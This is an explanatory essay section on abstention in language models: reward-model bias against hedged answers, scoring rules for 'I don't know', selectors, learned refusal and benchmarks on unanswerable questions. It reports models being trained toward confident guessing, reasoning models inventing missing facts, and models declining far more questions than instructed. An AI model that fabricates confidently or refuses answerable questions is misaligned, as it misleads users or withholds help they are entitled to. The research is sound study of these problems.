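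People do heed words of doubt when they have a reason to. Zhou and colleagues ran a quiz in which an AI assistant suggested the capital of a little-known country, and participants could either rely on the answer or plan to look it up. Relying on a correct answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and planning to look it up scored zero. Half of the assistant's answers were wrong, so someone who always relied on it would have scored zero over the 50 rounds. When the assistant used words of doubt only for wrong answers, participants made the right decision 97% of the time.

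Before these interactive rounds, a separate group of 25 people saw only the beginnings of replies and said whether they would rely on the assistant. They would have relied on about 90% of plain statements, the same share as for replies that began with words of certainty, so an assistant that never expresses doubt seems sure of everything. They would have relied on only about 10% of replies that began with doubt.

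False confidence also had lasting effects. In another version of the quiz, the assistant sounded sure of five wrong answers during the first 20 rounds. Participants made the right decision 76% of the time in the affected rounds and only 86% of the time later, when the assistant's wording was reliable again. When the assistant instead gave five unduly doubtful answers, participants began at 66% but recovered to 98%. Each version had only 25 participants, and the researchers left out the lowest-scoring fifth to remove careless ones.

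The quiz measured reliance rather than preference, so it doesn't contradict the preference data. A person can find "I'm not certain" less satisfying to read and still make better decisions because of it, but preference labels record only the dissatisfaction.

### How reward models score hedged answers

Newer reward models show the same bias under more controlled conditions. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on questions from four sets that cover general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They wrote each answer in a direct form, "The answer is", and in a hedged form that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". They argue that a competent reward model should rank the versions in this order:

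direct and correct ≥ hedged and correct ≥ hedged and wrong ≥ direct and wrong

The table shows how often each reward model followed two parts of this order, before and after the researchers corrected it. The figures are averages over the four question sets, each with equal weight.

| Reward model | Chose hedged wrong over direct wrong: before | After | Chose hedged correct over direct wrong: before | After |
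|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 34% | 46% | 40% | 49% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 5% | 60% | 28% | 60% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 13% | 64% | 53% | 74% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 26% | 70% | 52% | 75% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 5% | 60% | 46% | 72% |

Before the correction, all five reward models usually preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged wrong answer. The only exception was AllenAI-Llama-8B on the PlausibleQA question set, where it chose the hedged answer 63% of the time. Hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average, leaving the models no better than chance at choosing it over a direct wrong answer.

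The problem also affects newer reward models. Skywork-Llama-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time, lost 27.1 points of accuracy. DeBERTa, the model Zhou and colleagues tested, lost the least, 9.4 points, partly because it was already poor at these questions.

The reward models also penalized hedging on questions they got wrong. On MMLU questions where Skywork-Llama-8B gave the correct answer the highest score, it scored the direct version of that answer above the hedged version 99.7% of the time. On questions where it gave a wrong answer the highest score, it still scored the direct version higher 98.6% of the time. Its preference for direct answers therefore barely depended on whether it scored the correct answer highest.

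### Removing the penalty for doubt

The correction changes the reward model's internal representation of an answer without any retraining. Before the last layer produces a score, the network represents the question and answer as a long list of numbers, h. Fein and colleagues averaged these lists over many hedged answers and over the same answers without hedges, subtracted one average from the other, and scaled the difference to length 1. The result, p, is the direction in which hedging moves the representation. They then removed that direction from every new answer:

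corrected h = h − α × (p · h) × p

Here p · h measures how far the representation extends in the hedging direction, and α sets how much of it to remove. For example, if h = (3, 4), p = (1, 0) and α = 1, the corrected representation is (0, 4). The last layer then computes the reward score as usual.

With α at 1, the average accuracy lost to hedging fell from 22.6 points to almost zero, with the five results ranging from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 3.6. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%, so the correction didn't noticeably harm the reward models' general judgment. Skywork-Llama-8B's preferences between direct and hedged answers also became more sensible. On MMLU, it preferred the direct version 65% of the time when it could recognize the right answer and 34% of the time when it couldn't.

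Removing the hedging direction can also remove useful information. Fein and colleagues tested this by adding "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers, adapting a method from Leng and colleagues (2025), who used ratings from 0 to 10. They checked whether a reward model preferred high confidence more often on questions where it had identified the correct answer. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, the correction raised the correlation between the two from 0.18 to 0.39. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the full correction lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, while a half-strength correction left it unchanged. A developer would therefore have to tune the correction's strength, α, for each reward model.

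None of these tests included the reply "I don't know". A reward model that penalises "I'm not entirely sure" may well penalise an abstention even more, because an abstention expresses doubt without giving an answer, but this is still conjecture. The tests also used fixed phrases on questions with a single correct answer.

Even if the reward model never scores an abstention, an expression of doubt can push a correct answer below the threshold, just as jargon can lift an answer above it. An operator could remove expressions of doubt before scoring, or apply the correction. But if the language model tends to express doubt when it is wrong, the lower score also helps the threshold catch bad answers, so the operator should test the threshold with and without the change on labeled answers.

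### Rules for scoring "I don't know"

Developers can tell raters how to score a refusal instead of leaving it to their tastes. TruthfulQA counts "I don't know" as truthful but not informative. A system that always gives that reply gets a perfect score for truthfulness but zero on the combined measure of truthful and informative answers, where an honest refusal earns no more than a falsehood.

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, give AI judges a scale with more steps. Their guidelines for honesty, which follow those of an earlier project called Tulu 3, include these scores:

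| Reply | Honesty score | Rescaled from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and confident | 5 | 1 |
| Correct but uncertain | 4 | 0.75 |
| "I don't know" | 3 | 0.5 |
| Wrong and uncertain | 2 | 0.25 |
| Wrong and confident | 1 | 0 |

This scale places a refusal above any entirely wrong answer, as someone who wants honest systems would ask, but it never makes hedging the best choice. If a model has a 30% chance of being right, a confident answer earns 0.3 on average, a hedged answer 0.4 and a refusal 0.5. At 70%, the averages are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. A hedged answer's average score is always halfway between those of a confident answer and a refusal, so a model trained only on this score would learn either to answer confidently or to refuse.

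These judges score honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness and how well the reply follows the instruction under separate guidelines. A confident wrong answer to "How many people watched?" might score well on following the instruction, while "I don't know" might score badly. Whether the refusal gets the higher overall score then depends on how the developer combines the separate scores.

There is some evidence that instructions change human ratings too. Hosking and colleagues also collected overall quality scores from people who had first checked each text for errors. In almost every case, those scores were more closely related to the errors than were scores from people who had rated quality alone. Asking raters to check the facts before they choose could therefore make them less likely to prefer wrong answers to refusals. But no instruction helps when the rater misses the error. Under the scale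 above, a judge who mistakes a confident wrong answer for a correct one will give it 5 and give "I don't know" 3.

### How missed errors discourage refusal

A short calculation shows how much this matters for training. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a refusal earns r₀. A wrong answer earns 0 if the rater notices the error and 1 if the rater misses it, which happens with probability u. If the model has probability p of being right, its expected reward for answering is

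p + (1 − p) × u

Refusing earns more only if r₀ > p + (1 − p) × u, which is the same as

p < (r₀ − u) / (1 − u)

The table shows how low the chance of being right must fall before refusing is better than answering. A refusal value of 0.5 suits cases where a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, and 0.75 suits cases where a wrong answer does three times as much harm.

| Errors missed (u) | Refuse below, r₀ = 0.5 | Refuse below, r₀ = 0.75 |
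|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 75% |
| 20% | 38% | 69% |
| 40% | 17% | 58% |
| 60% | never | 38% |
| 80% | never | never |

With r₀ at 0.5, raters who catch every error teach the model to refuse when it is more likely to be wrong than right. If raters miss 40% of errors, guessing earns the model more reward than refusing even when it has only a 20% chance of being right. The model then learns to guess even though the raters value "I don't know" exactly as the developer intended.

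Training on comparisons has the same effect. Suppose raters always choose "I don't know" over an error they notice, and always choose an answer they believe over "I don't know". The refusal then wins only when the answer is wrong and the rater notices, which has probability (1 − p) × (1 − u). With p at 20% and u at 40%, that is 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%. The answer is wrong 80% of the time but wins 52% of the comparisons, so a reward model trained on them would score it slightly above the refusal. The refusal wins most comparisons only if p is below 17%, the same limit as in the table.

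The effect becomes stronger if an assertive tone makes raters miss more errors. Judging from Hosking and colleagues' figures, crowdworkers missed about 43% of factual errors in cautious texts and 91% in assertive ones. If these rates applied to short answers, a model with a 30% chance of being right would score 0.60 on average for a cautious answer and 0.94 for an assertive one, compared with 0.5 for a refusal. Training would then favor confident guessing, even if raters had no preference for confidence itself.

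Raters also reject some correct answers, which has the opposite effect to accepting wrong ones. If they accept 40% of wrong answers but reject no correct ones, refusing scores higher than answering when the chance of being correct is below 17%. If they also reject 10% of correct answers, that threshold rises to 20%. This offsets only a little of the damage, and it also lowers the average reward for correct answers.

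A developer could raise the reward for refusing. When u is 40%, a reward of 0.7 for refusing restores the intended threshold of 50%. But u varies from question to question. Where raters catch every error, the same reward would teach the model to refuse whenever its chance of being right is below 70%, so it would withhold many answers that are probably correct. Better checking avoids this side effect because it lowers u itself.

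When the threshold is applied outside the language model, as in GopherCite, nobody has to choose a reward r₀ for refusals in training, and raters who dislike "I don't know" can't influence how often the system declines. But the reward model still learns from raters who miss errors. If an answer has probability p of being right and raters approve a fraction u of wrong answers, a reward model that predicts their approval perfectly gives the answer a score of p + (1 − p) × u instead of p. With u at 40%, an answer scored at 75% has only a 58% chance of being right.

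If raters miss the same share of errors on every subject, the ranking of the answers stays the same. An operator can then correct the threshold with a smaller set of labels from people who have time to check each answer. Without those labels, the operator would underestimate the error rate. For example, if raters mark 10% of the displayed answers as bad but miss 40% of the errors, the true error rate is about 17%.

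Better labels at this stage can't fully fix the threshold if errors are more convincing on some subjects than on others. Suppose answers on one subject are right 50% of the time and raters miss 80% of the errors, while answers on another are right 80% of the time and raters miss only 10% of the errors. The reward model would estimate a 90% chance that an answer is right on the first subject and 82% on the second. With a threshold of 85%, the system would show answers on the first subject, which are wrong half of the time, and decline to answer on the second, where it is usually right. To rank the answers correctly, the developer would have to retrain the reward model on carefully checked answers or add another signal of whether an answer is right.

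## Other confidence scores and learned refusal

A system can decide when to say "I don't know" without a reward model. It can compare another score, such as the answering model's own estimate of how likely its answer is to be true, with a threshold. Developers can instead train the answering model to write the refusal itself.

| Approach | What developers need | Extra work for each question | What an operator can change later |
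|---|---|---|---|
| Reward score | Human comparisons of answers | A second network scores every candidate | The threshold |
| Likelihood | Access to the answering model's probabilities | Almost none | The threshold |
| The model's own estimate | A prompt, and labeled answers for calibration | One more pass through the answering model | The threshold |
| Agreement among samples | A way to tell whether two answers mean the same | Several more answers | The threshold |
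| Trained selector | Answers labeled right or wrong | The selector scores the answer | The threshold |
| Learned refusal | Examples of refusals, or rewards for them | None | The prompt, but nothing else without retraining |

### Scores that need no reward model

Likelihood takes the least extra compute of any confidence score, because the answering model calculates it anyway. It depends heavily on the answer's length and wording, and in the GopherCite tests it was worse than the reward score at separating good answers from bad ones.

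Agreement among samples measures how consistently the model answers the same question. If eight of ten answers put the Lake Placid crowd at 4,000, the model probably has some basis for the figure, whereas ten different figures suggest guessing. Semantic entropy, the score that Dong and Shinnou used, applies the same idea to answers whose wording varies. The method multiplies the computation needed to answer, and it misses errors that the model makes every time. For example, a model that has wrongly learned that Lake Placid hosted the 1936 Games may repeat this in all ten answers.

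The answering model can also judge its own work, as the models that Gui and colleagues tested did. The resulting score compares how strongly the model favors "True" and "False" as the next word:

P(True) = σ(score of "True" − score of "False")

If the score of "True" is 2 higher than the score of "False", P(True) is 88%. Computing P(True) takes only one short additional pass, but a model that has learned a falsehood may also give it a high P(True).

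A selector is a separate network, or a separately trained copy of the answering model, that learns from answers labeled right or wrong. It does the same job as the outcome reward model in Lambert's textbook, so results on selectors show what a reward threshold might achieve if the reward model were trained on correctness labels instead of preferences.

Menick and colleagues compared the reward score only with likelihood, so their test doesn't show whether GopherCite's reward model would also have beaten P(True), agreement or a selector.

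### A selector compared with the model's own estimate

A study from October 2026, *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compares P(True) with a selector on the same answers. Qwen3-14B, an open language model with 14 billion parameters, answered 2,000 questions from TriviaQA and 500 from NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions without the supporting pages. The model had no access to a search engine. Each method then selected which answers to show.

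To train the selector, the researchers had Qwen3-14B answer 2,000 other TriviaQA questions four times each. A program marked the 8,000 answers right or wrong by comparing them with lists of accepted answers, and the selector learned to predict the mark from the question and answer alone. The researchers trained it three times with different random seeds. They calibrated both scores with logistic fits on 500 more TriviaQA questions and used the same fits for NQ-Open.

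The tests used thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85 with the study's points system, in which declining every question earns zero and a stricter threshold increases the penalty for errors. The table averages coverage and points over the two thresholds and, for the selector, also over the three seeds. For selective risk, it pools all the displayed answers.

| Score | TriviaQA: coverage | Selective risk | Points per 100 questions | NQ-Open: coverage | Selective risk | Points per 100 questions |
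|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True), uncalibrated | 71.0% | 35.7% | −7.5 | 50.7% | 70.4% | −22.9 |
| P(True), calibrated | 20.2% | 23.0% | +2.4 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −3.1 |
| Selector, calibrated | 30.9% | 14.5% | +4.2 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −1.2 |

Calibration made a large difference to P(True) even though it left the answers' ranking unchanged. The raw estimates were far too high, so most answers passed both thresholds.

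On TriviaQA, the selector beat calibrated P(True) by 1.8 points per 100 questions (99% confidence interval 1.0 to 2.6), and did so with all three seeds. The averages combine thresholds with different results. At 0.65, both methods answered about 40% of the questions, but the risk was 16.2% with the selector and 23.0% with P(True). At 0.85, P(True) let through only two of the 2,000 answers, while the selector let through 21%, of which 11.3% were wrong. Nearly all of the increase in coverage therefore comes from the stricter threshold.

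The selector was trained on 8,000 labeled answers that P(True) had not used, so the researchers also fit a new curve to the P(True) scores with those labels. This barely changed the results. The gain therefore came from training a network that takes the question and answer as input, not from fitting the old score to more data.

On NQ-Open, the selector did worse than P(True) at the stricter threshold. P(True) showed only one answer, which was wrong, and lost 0.2 points per 100 questions. The selector showed 4.3% of the answers and lost 0.8 points, because a third of the answers it showed were wrong, above the threshold's 15% limit.

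Yet the selector ranked NQ-Open answers better than P(True) did, with an AUROC of 0.79 compared with 0.65. The problem is more likely calibration, because the curve was fitted on TriviaQA and its probabilities were too high for the new questions. Fitting the curve to labeled NQ-Open answers might correct this, but the researchers didn't try it.

One person, helped by ChatGPT, reviewed 150 responses and accepted 40 that the program had marked wrong because their wording was not on the list. Correcting these marks hardly changed the selector's advantage on TriviaQA. On NQ-Open, the selector's result became −0.4 points, with an interval that includes zero, so the selector may have done about as well as declining everything.

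### Refusals that the model learns to write

WebGPT learned to browse and write from about 6,000 human demonstrations. Menick and colleagues note that in some of these, people dodged the question, so WebGPT could also be evasive to varying degrees, by giving a general reply or addressing only part of the question.

The rating instructions for *WebGPT* may also have encouraged evasion. Raters had to consider first whether an answer contained unsupported information, and only then whether it answered the core question. A cautious reply that missed the point could therefore rank above a direct one with an unsupported claim.

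WebGPT's developers report that it almost always tried to answer TruthfulQA questions, while the larger version of GPT-3 replied "I have no comment" to 49% of them when given a prompt that encouraged caution. Still, 75% of WebGPT's answers were true and 54% were both true and informative, so about a fifth were true but uninformative. For GopherCite that share was 0.2%. Part of WebGPT's share arose because the developers cut its answers to 50 tokens (short pieces of text) and accidentally left about 3% of them empty.

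An operator can't easily make WebGPT less evasive, because its evasiveness comes from the demonstrations and the raters' choices. By contrast, GopherCite's operator can lower the reward-model score required for an answer.

### Reward models that prefer a refusal to an error

Ordinary preference data often contain no refusals at all. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Rejection Improves Reliability*, added them and trained a reward model to rank replies in this order:

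right answer > refusal > wrong answer

They call the method reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback. The "knowledge" is whether the answering model can solve the question, which they test by sampling several answers. Training pairs for the reward model then depend on the result:

| Sampled answers | Preferred reply | Rejected reply |
|---|---|---|
| All right | A right answer | A refusal |
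| Some right, some wrong | A right answer | A wrong answer |
| All wrong | A refusal | A wrong answer |

Arithmetic is convenient because a calculator can check every answer, so no rater can miss an error and reward a wrong guess. For questions without known answers, Xu and colleagues used agreement among the samples. If more than half gave the same answer, the preference pair favored answering, and otherwise it favored refusing.

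The rule for making pairs largely determines the trade-off between answering and refusing before training begins. When a model gets one sample in ten right, no pair includes a refusal, so the data don't directly determine whether refusing should score above trying to answer. A developer who wanted more caution would have to change the rule, make new pairs and train both models again.

Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 Chat, a model with 7 billion parameters, and tested it on arithmetic and on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The table shows the results per 100 questions, calculated from their reported rates.

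| Training | Arithmetic: right | Refused | Wrong | GSM8K: right | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.1 | 4.5 | 59.4 | 24.6 | 1.6 | 73.8 |
| Reward model for helpfulness only | 27.4 | 31.7 | 40.9 | 17.4 | 25.5 | 57.1 |
| Fixed rewards: 1 right, 0 refused, −1 wrong | 27.6 | 40.0 | 32.4 | 8.6 | 51.0 | 40.4 |
| Reward model that ranks refusals above errors | 31.9 | 56.2 | 11.9 | 17.0 | 42.6 | 40.4 |

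On arithmetic, the new reward model removed 47 wrong answers and four right ones. This is a far better ratio than any threshold on GopherCite achieved, although the model was also wrong far more often to begin with. On GSM8K, it removed 33 wrong answers and eight right ones. Refusing the same number of questions at random would have removed about ten right answers, so the model had learned to refuse more often but had learned little about which problems to refuse. Training for GSM8K had relied on agreement among samples, which may explain part of the difference between the two results.

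Llama 2 is now several generations old. Its arithmetic errors follow a pattern that a network can learn, since larger numbers are harder. Factual questions contain fewer such clues to which answers will be wrong.

### Penalties for wrong answers

Developers can also skip the reward model and assign rewards by rule. If a right answer earns 1 and both errors and refusals earn 0, guessing is worthwhile whenever the model has any chance of being right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* reports that this rule did badly in an earlier round of experiments. Versions of Qwen3-14B that also lost points for errors scored higher than those trained with this rule, by 17 points per 100 questions on TriviaQA and 31 on NQ-Open.

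*KnowRL* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with several rewards, including one for refusing. Changing the reward for refusing to −1 significantly increased the rate of wrong answers. But training with only the reward for factual reasoning gave the best results on two reasoning benchmarks, so adding the other rewards may have lowered those scores.

The main experiments in the October 2026 study tested four variants of a penalty for errors. In each, the prompt stated a confidence threshold, and the model had to give a short answer or reply "IDK". The researchers trained models with each variant using three seeds, 504 questions and thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90. They then tested the models at 0.65 and 0.85, thresholds not used in training.

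The variants differed in how many replies the training compared at a time, whether each question appeared with one threshold or all three, and whether the penalty for an error depended on the stated threshold. The table also shows the selector and the untrained model with the same prompt.

| Method | TriviaQA: coverage | Selective risk | Points per 100 questions | NQ-Open: points per 100 questions |
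|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only, no training | 79.4% | 42.9% | −14.1 | −27.9 |
| One threshold per question, groups of four | 27.5% | 28.7% | −0.9 | −3.8 |
| One threshold per question, groups of eight | 31.0% | 25.7% | −0.1 | −3.6 |
| All three thresholds, groups of eight | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.9 | −2.3 |
| All three thresholds, groups of eight, penalty fixed at 0.75 | 46.3% | 31.0% | −2.7 | −7.7 |
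| Selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +4.2 | −1.2 |

Training made the model much more cautious than the prompt alone did, but none of the three changes reliably improved on the variant it was compared with. For example, making the penalty follow the stated threshold raised the TriviaQA result by 5.1 and 7.5 points with two seeds but lowered it by 1.9 points with the third.

The selector outperformed every variant, but it trained on 2,000 questions and the others on 504. Its training still took less time, at under 40 minutes per run (not counting the time to generate its training answers) compared with about two hours. In use, the selector takes longer because it needs a second pass, while a model that writes its own "IDK" does not. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* also mentions TruthRL, which succeeded with separate rewards for right answers, refusals and errors but used different data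 and a language model to check correctness. The failure to find a clear gain may therefore reflect this particular training recipe.

### Whether a stated threshold works as a setting

In these experiments, putting the threshold in the prompt mostly failed to make learned refusal as flexible as an external rule. When the threshold rose from 0.65 to 0.85, coverage on TriviaQA fell by only 2.0 percentage points in the variant whose penalty followed the threshold and by 2.2 in the variant with a fixed penalty. The selector's coverage fell from about 41% to 21%.

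The arithmetic of the training suggests one reason. The algorithm judges each reply by its reward minus the average reward of the other replies in its group. Suppose that a group contains one right answer and three wrong ones. At a threshold of 0.65, the right answer earns 0.35 and each wrong one −0.65, so the right answer's advantage is

0.35 − (−0.65) = 1

At 0.85, the rewards are 0.15 and −0.85, and the advantage is again 1. The threshold cancels out unless the group includes a refusal. With one refusal and three wrong answers, the refusal's advantage is 0.65 at the lower threshold and 0.85 at the higher one. A model that rarely refuses at the start of training will therefore learn little about what the threshold means. The researchers note this property of the reward but don't claim that it caused their results.

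### Whether confidence drives refusal

A model can't follow a stated threshold unless its confidence affects what it does. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether it does, using 1,000 factual questions with four possible answers each. They first made the models choose an answer, recorded the probability of the chosen option, and calibrated that probability using other questions. They then asked the same questions again with abstaining as a fifth option.

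Most of the results concern GPT-4o, which was right on about 64% of the questions when it had to answer. With the option to abstain, it declined to answer 56.6% of them, answered 30.0% correctly and got 13.4% wrong. The confidence recorded earlier predicted abstentions far better than did the question's difficulty, its wording or how easily a search could find relevant text. In a regression with all these factors, the effect of confidence was about nine times as large as the next largest. GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer when its confidence was about 77%.

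But GPT-4o made poor use of this signal. It declined more than half of the questions, yet its accuracy on the rest rose only from 64% to 69%. On a separate set of questions, the same confidence measure had an AUROC of 0.90. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with equal spread, using an external threshold on a measure with that AUROC to decline the same share of questions would give an accuracy of about 94% on the rest. The prompt may account for some of the gap. It said that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one, so GPT-4o's refusals may have depended on whether a question looked like a trick as well as on its confidence.

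To test whether confidence affects abstention, Kumaran and colleagues changed the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, an open model. They subtracted its average activity on 25 low-confidence questions from its average on 25 high-confidence questions. Adding this difference while the model processed a new question made it abstain less, and subtracting the difference made it abstain more. The model abstained on 28% of questions without any change, 7% with the strongest addition, and 66.5% with the strongest subtraction. The accuracy of the answers it gave moved only from 54% to 59%.

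This is good evidence that something inside the model controls how often it abstains, but weaker evidence that it is confidence in the answer. Kumaran and colleagues chose the 50 questions by how far the probability of the best answer exceeded the probability of the option to abstain, so the difference they added may partly represent a tendency to abstain. In their statistical analysis, they attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence, but they count a drop in the probability of abstaining as part of that shift.

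In the last experiment, they told the models to abstain below a stated confidence, from 0% to 100%. Here the threshold did work as a setting. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but not at the stated level. The stated threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain was roughly

1.8 × confidence − 98

with both in percent. At 80% confidence this gives 46%, so GPT-4o was much more cautious than its instructions. Its accuracy rose by only about one percentage point for every ten points on the threshold.

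Other models behaved differently. Gemma 3 27B almost ignored the instruction until the researchers tried 20 rewordings and picked the one that worked best. When free to decide whether to answer, DeepSeek's model abstained on 82% of the questions and Gemma on 27%. An operator who relies on a stated threshold would therefore have to remeasure its effect for every new model and perhaps every new prompt.

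### Questions that have no answer

All of those questions had an answer among the options, so the only issue was whether the model knew it. People also ask questions that nobody could answer as written. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner who says the vet prescribed 5 milligrams of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give, but doesn't mention the dog's weight.

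A reward threshold may not help here. A reply of "100 milligrams" could come with an accurate quotation about the drug, and a reward model trained mostly on answerable questions might not score it lower. Checking whether samples agree would also miss the problem if the model assumed the same weight each time. Even if the score were low, "I don't know" would be a poor reply, because the owner could easily supply the missing information.

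Questions with false premises raise a similar problem. *WebGPT* reports that the system usually accepted the assumptions in a question, and a web page that repeats a false assumption can supply a convincing quotation.

Kirichenko and colleagues assembled 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions to measure how often models declined when they should. Some of the questions have no known answer. Others rest on a false premise, leave out essential information, ask about matters of taste or concern events after the model's training. The researchers defined declining broadly, also counting replies with clear caveats or partial answers.

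The 20 tested models did well on questions whose answer nobody knows and badly on most of the rest. On one medical dataset with missing information, they almost never declined. Model size hardly mattered. Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had nearly the same average.

Training models to reason at length made them worse at declining, by 24% on average. This figure comes from comparing two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from: DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. Declining got worse even in mathematics, where reasoning training had made the models' answers more accurate. When the researchers removed the facts needed to solve a problem, the reasoning models often invented them. Sometimes the models expressed doubt in their reasoning but left it out of the final answer.

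Kirichenko and colleagues also tested one model family at each stage of its training. Fine-tuning on examples and then on human preferences generally made the models better at declining, except when a question left out essential context. The last stage, which rewarded answers that a program could verify, made them worse at declining. The researchers suspect that such rewards push a model toward definite answers. This fits the Qwen3-14B experiments, where rewarding only right answers gave poor results.

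A language model that agreed with human labels 88% of the time judged the replies. Stronger models have since replaced all of the ones tested, but in 2026 Lei and colleagues found the same pattern in four newer models.

In *AbstentionBench*, a simple system prompt describing when to decline improved both ordinary and reasoning models and caused little unnecessary declining. An external threshold can't do this because it is applied to the answer, after the model has already accepted the question.

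### The case for each approach

The best argument for an external threshold is that an operator can change and check it. A medical service and a trivia game can use the same answering model with different thresholds. The operator can log every score, have people rate a sample of the withheld answers, and calculate a bound on the error rate. With learned refusal, the model often hasn't written an answer that people could rate. Someone would have to ask again and tell the model to answer anyway, and that answer might differ from the one it would otherwise have given.

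The threshold also separates answering from deciding when to refuse. In the October 2026 study, the selector improved the choice of answers without changing any of them. Reinforcement learning changes both what the model writes and when it refuses, so an operator who sees fewer errors can't be sure which change was responsible. However, the threshold requires a second model that operators must train, run and keep up to date, and it can only discard what the answering model produces.

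The best argument for learned refusal is that the model's reply can identify the problem. It can include a request for the dog's weight, a correction that the 1936 Games took place elsewhere, or a note that the model found the date of the opening ceremony but no figure for the crowd. The model may also use signals inside the network that don't appear in the text of the answer, while a separate reward model receives only that text. The arithmetic results of Xu and colleagues show how well learned refusal can work when the training data match the model's limits.

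However, those limits change when a developer improves the answering model. The developer then has to find out again which questions the model can't answer, or it will keep refusing questions it could now get right. An external threshold also needs new labels after such a change, but far fewer than retraining does.

A system can combine a model that asks for missing information with a threshold that checks its answers. The designers would need to exempt refusals and requests for information from the threshold. If they instead used a reward model to choose between "How much does your dog weigh?" and "100 milligrams", the outcome would depend on whether that model penalizes replies that don't answer the question.
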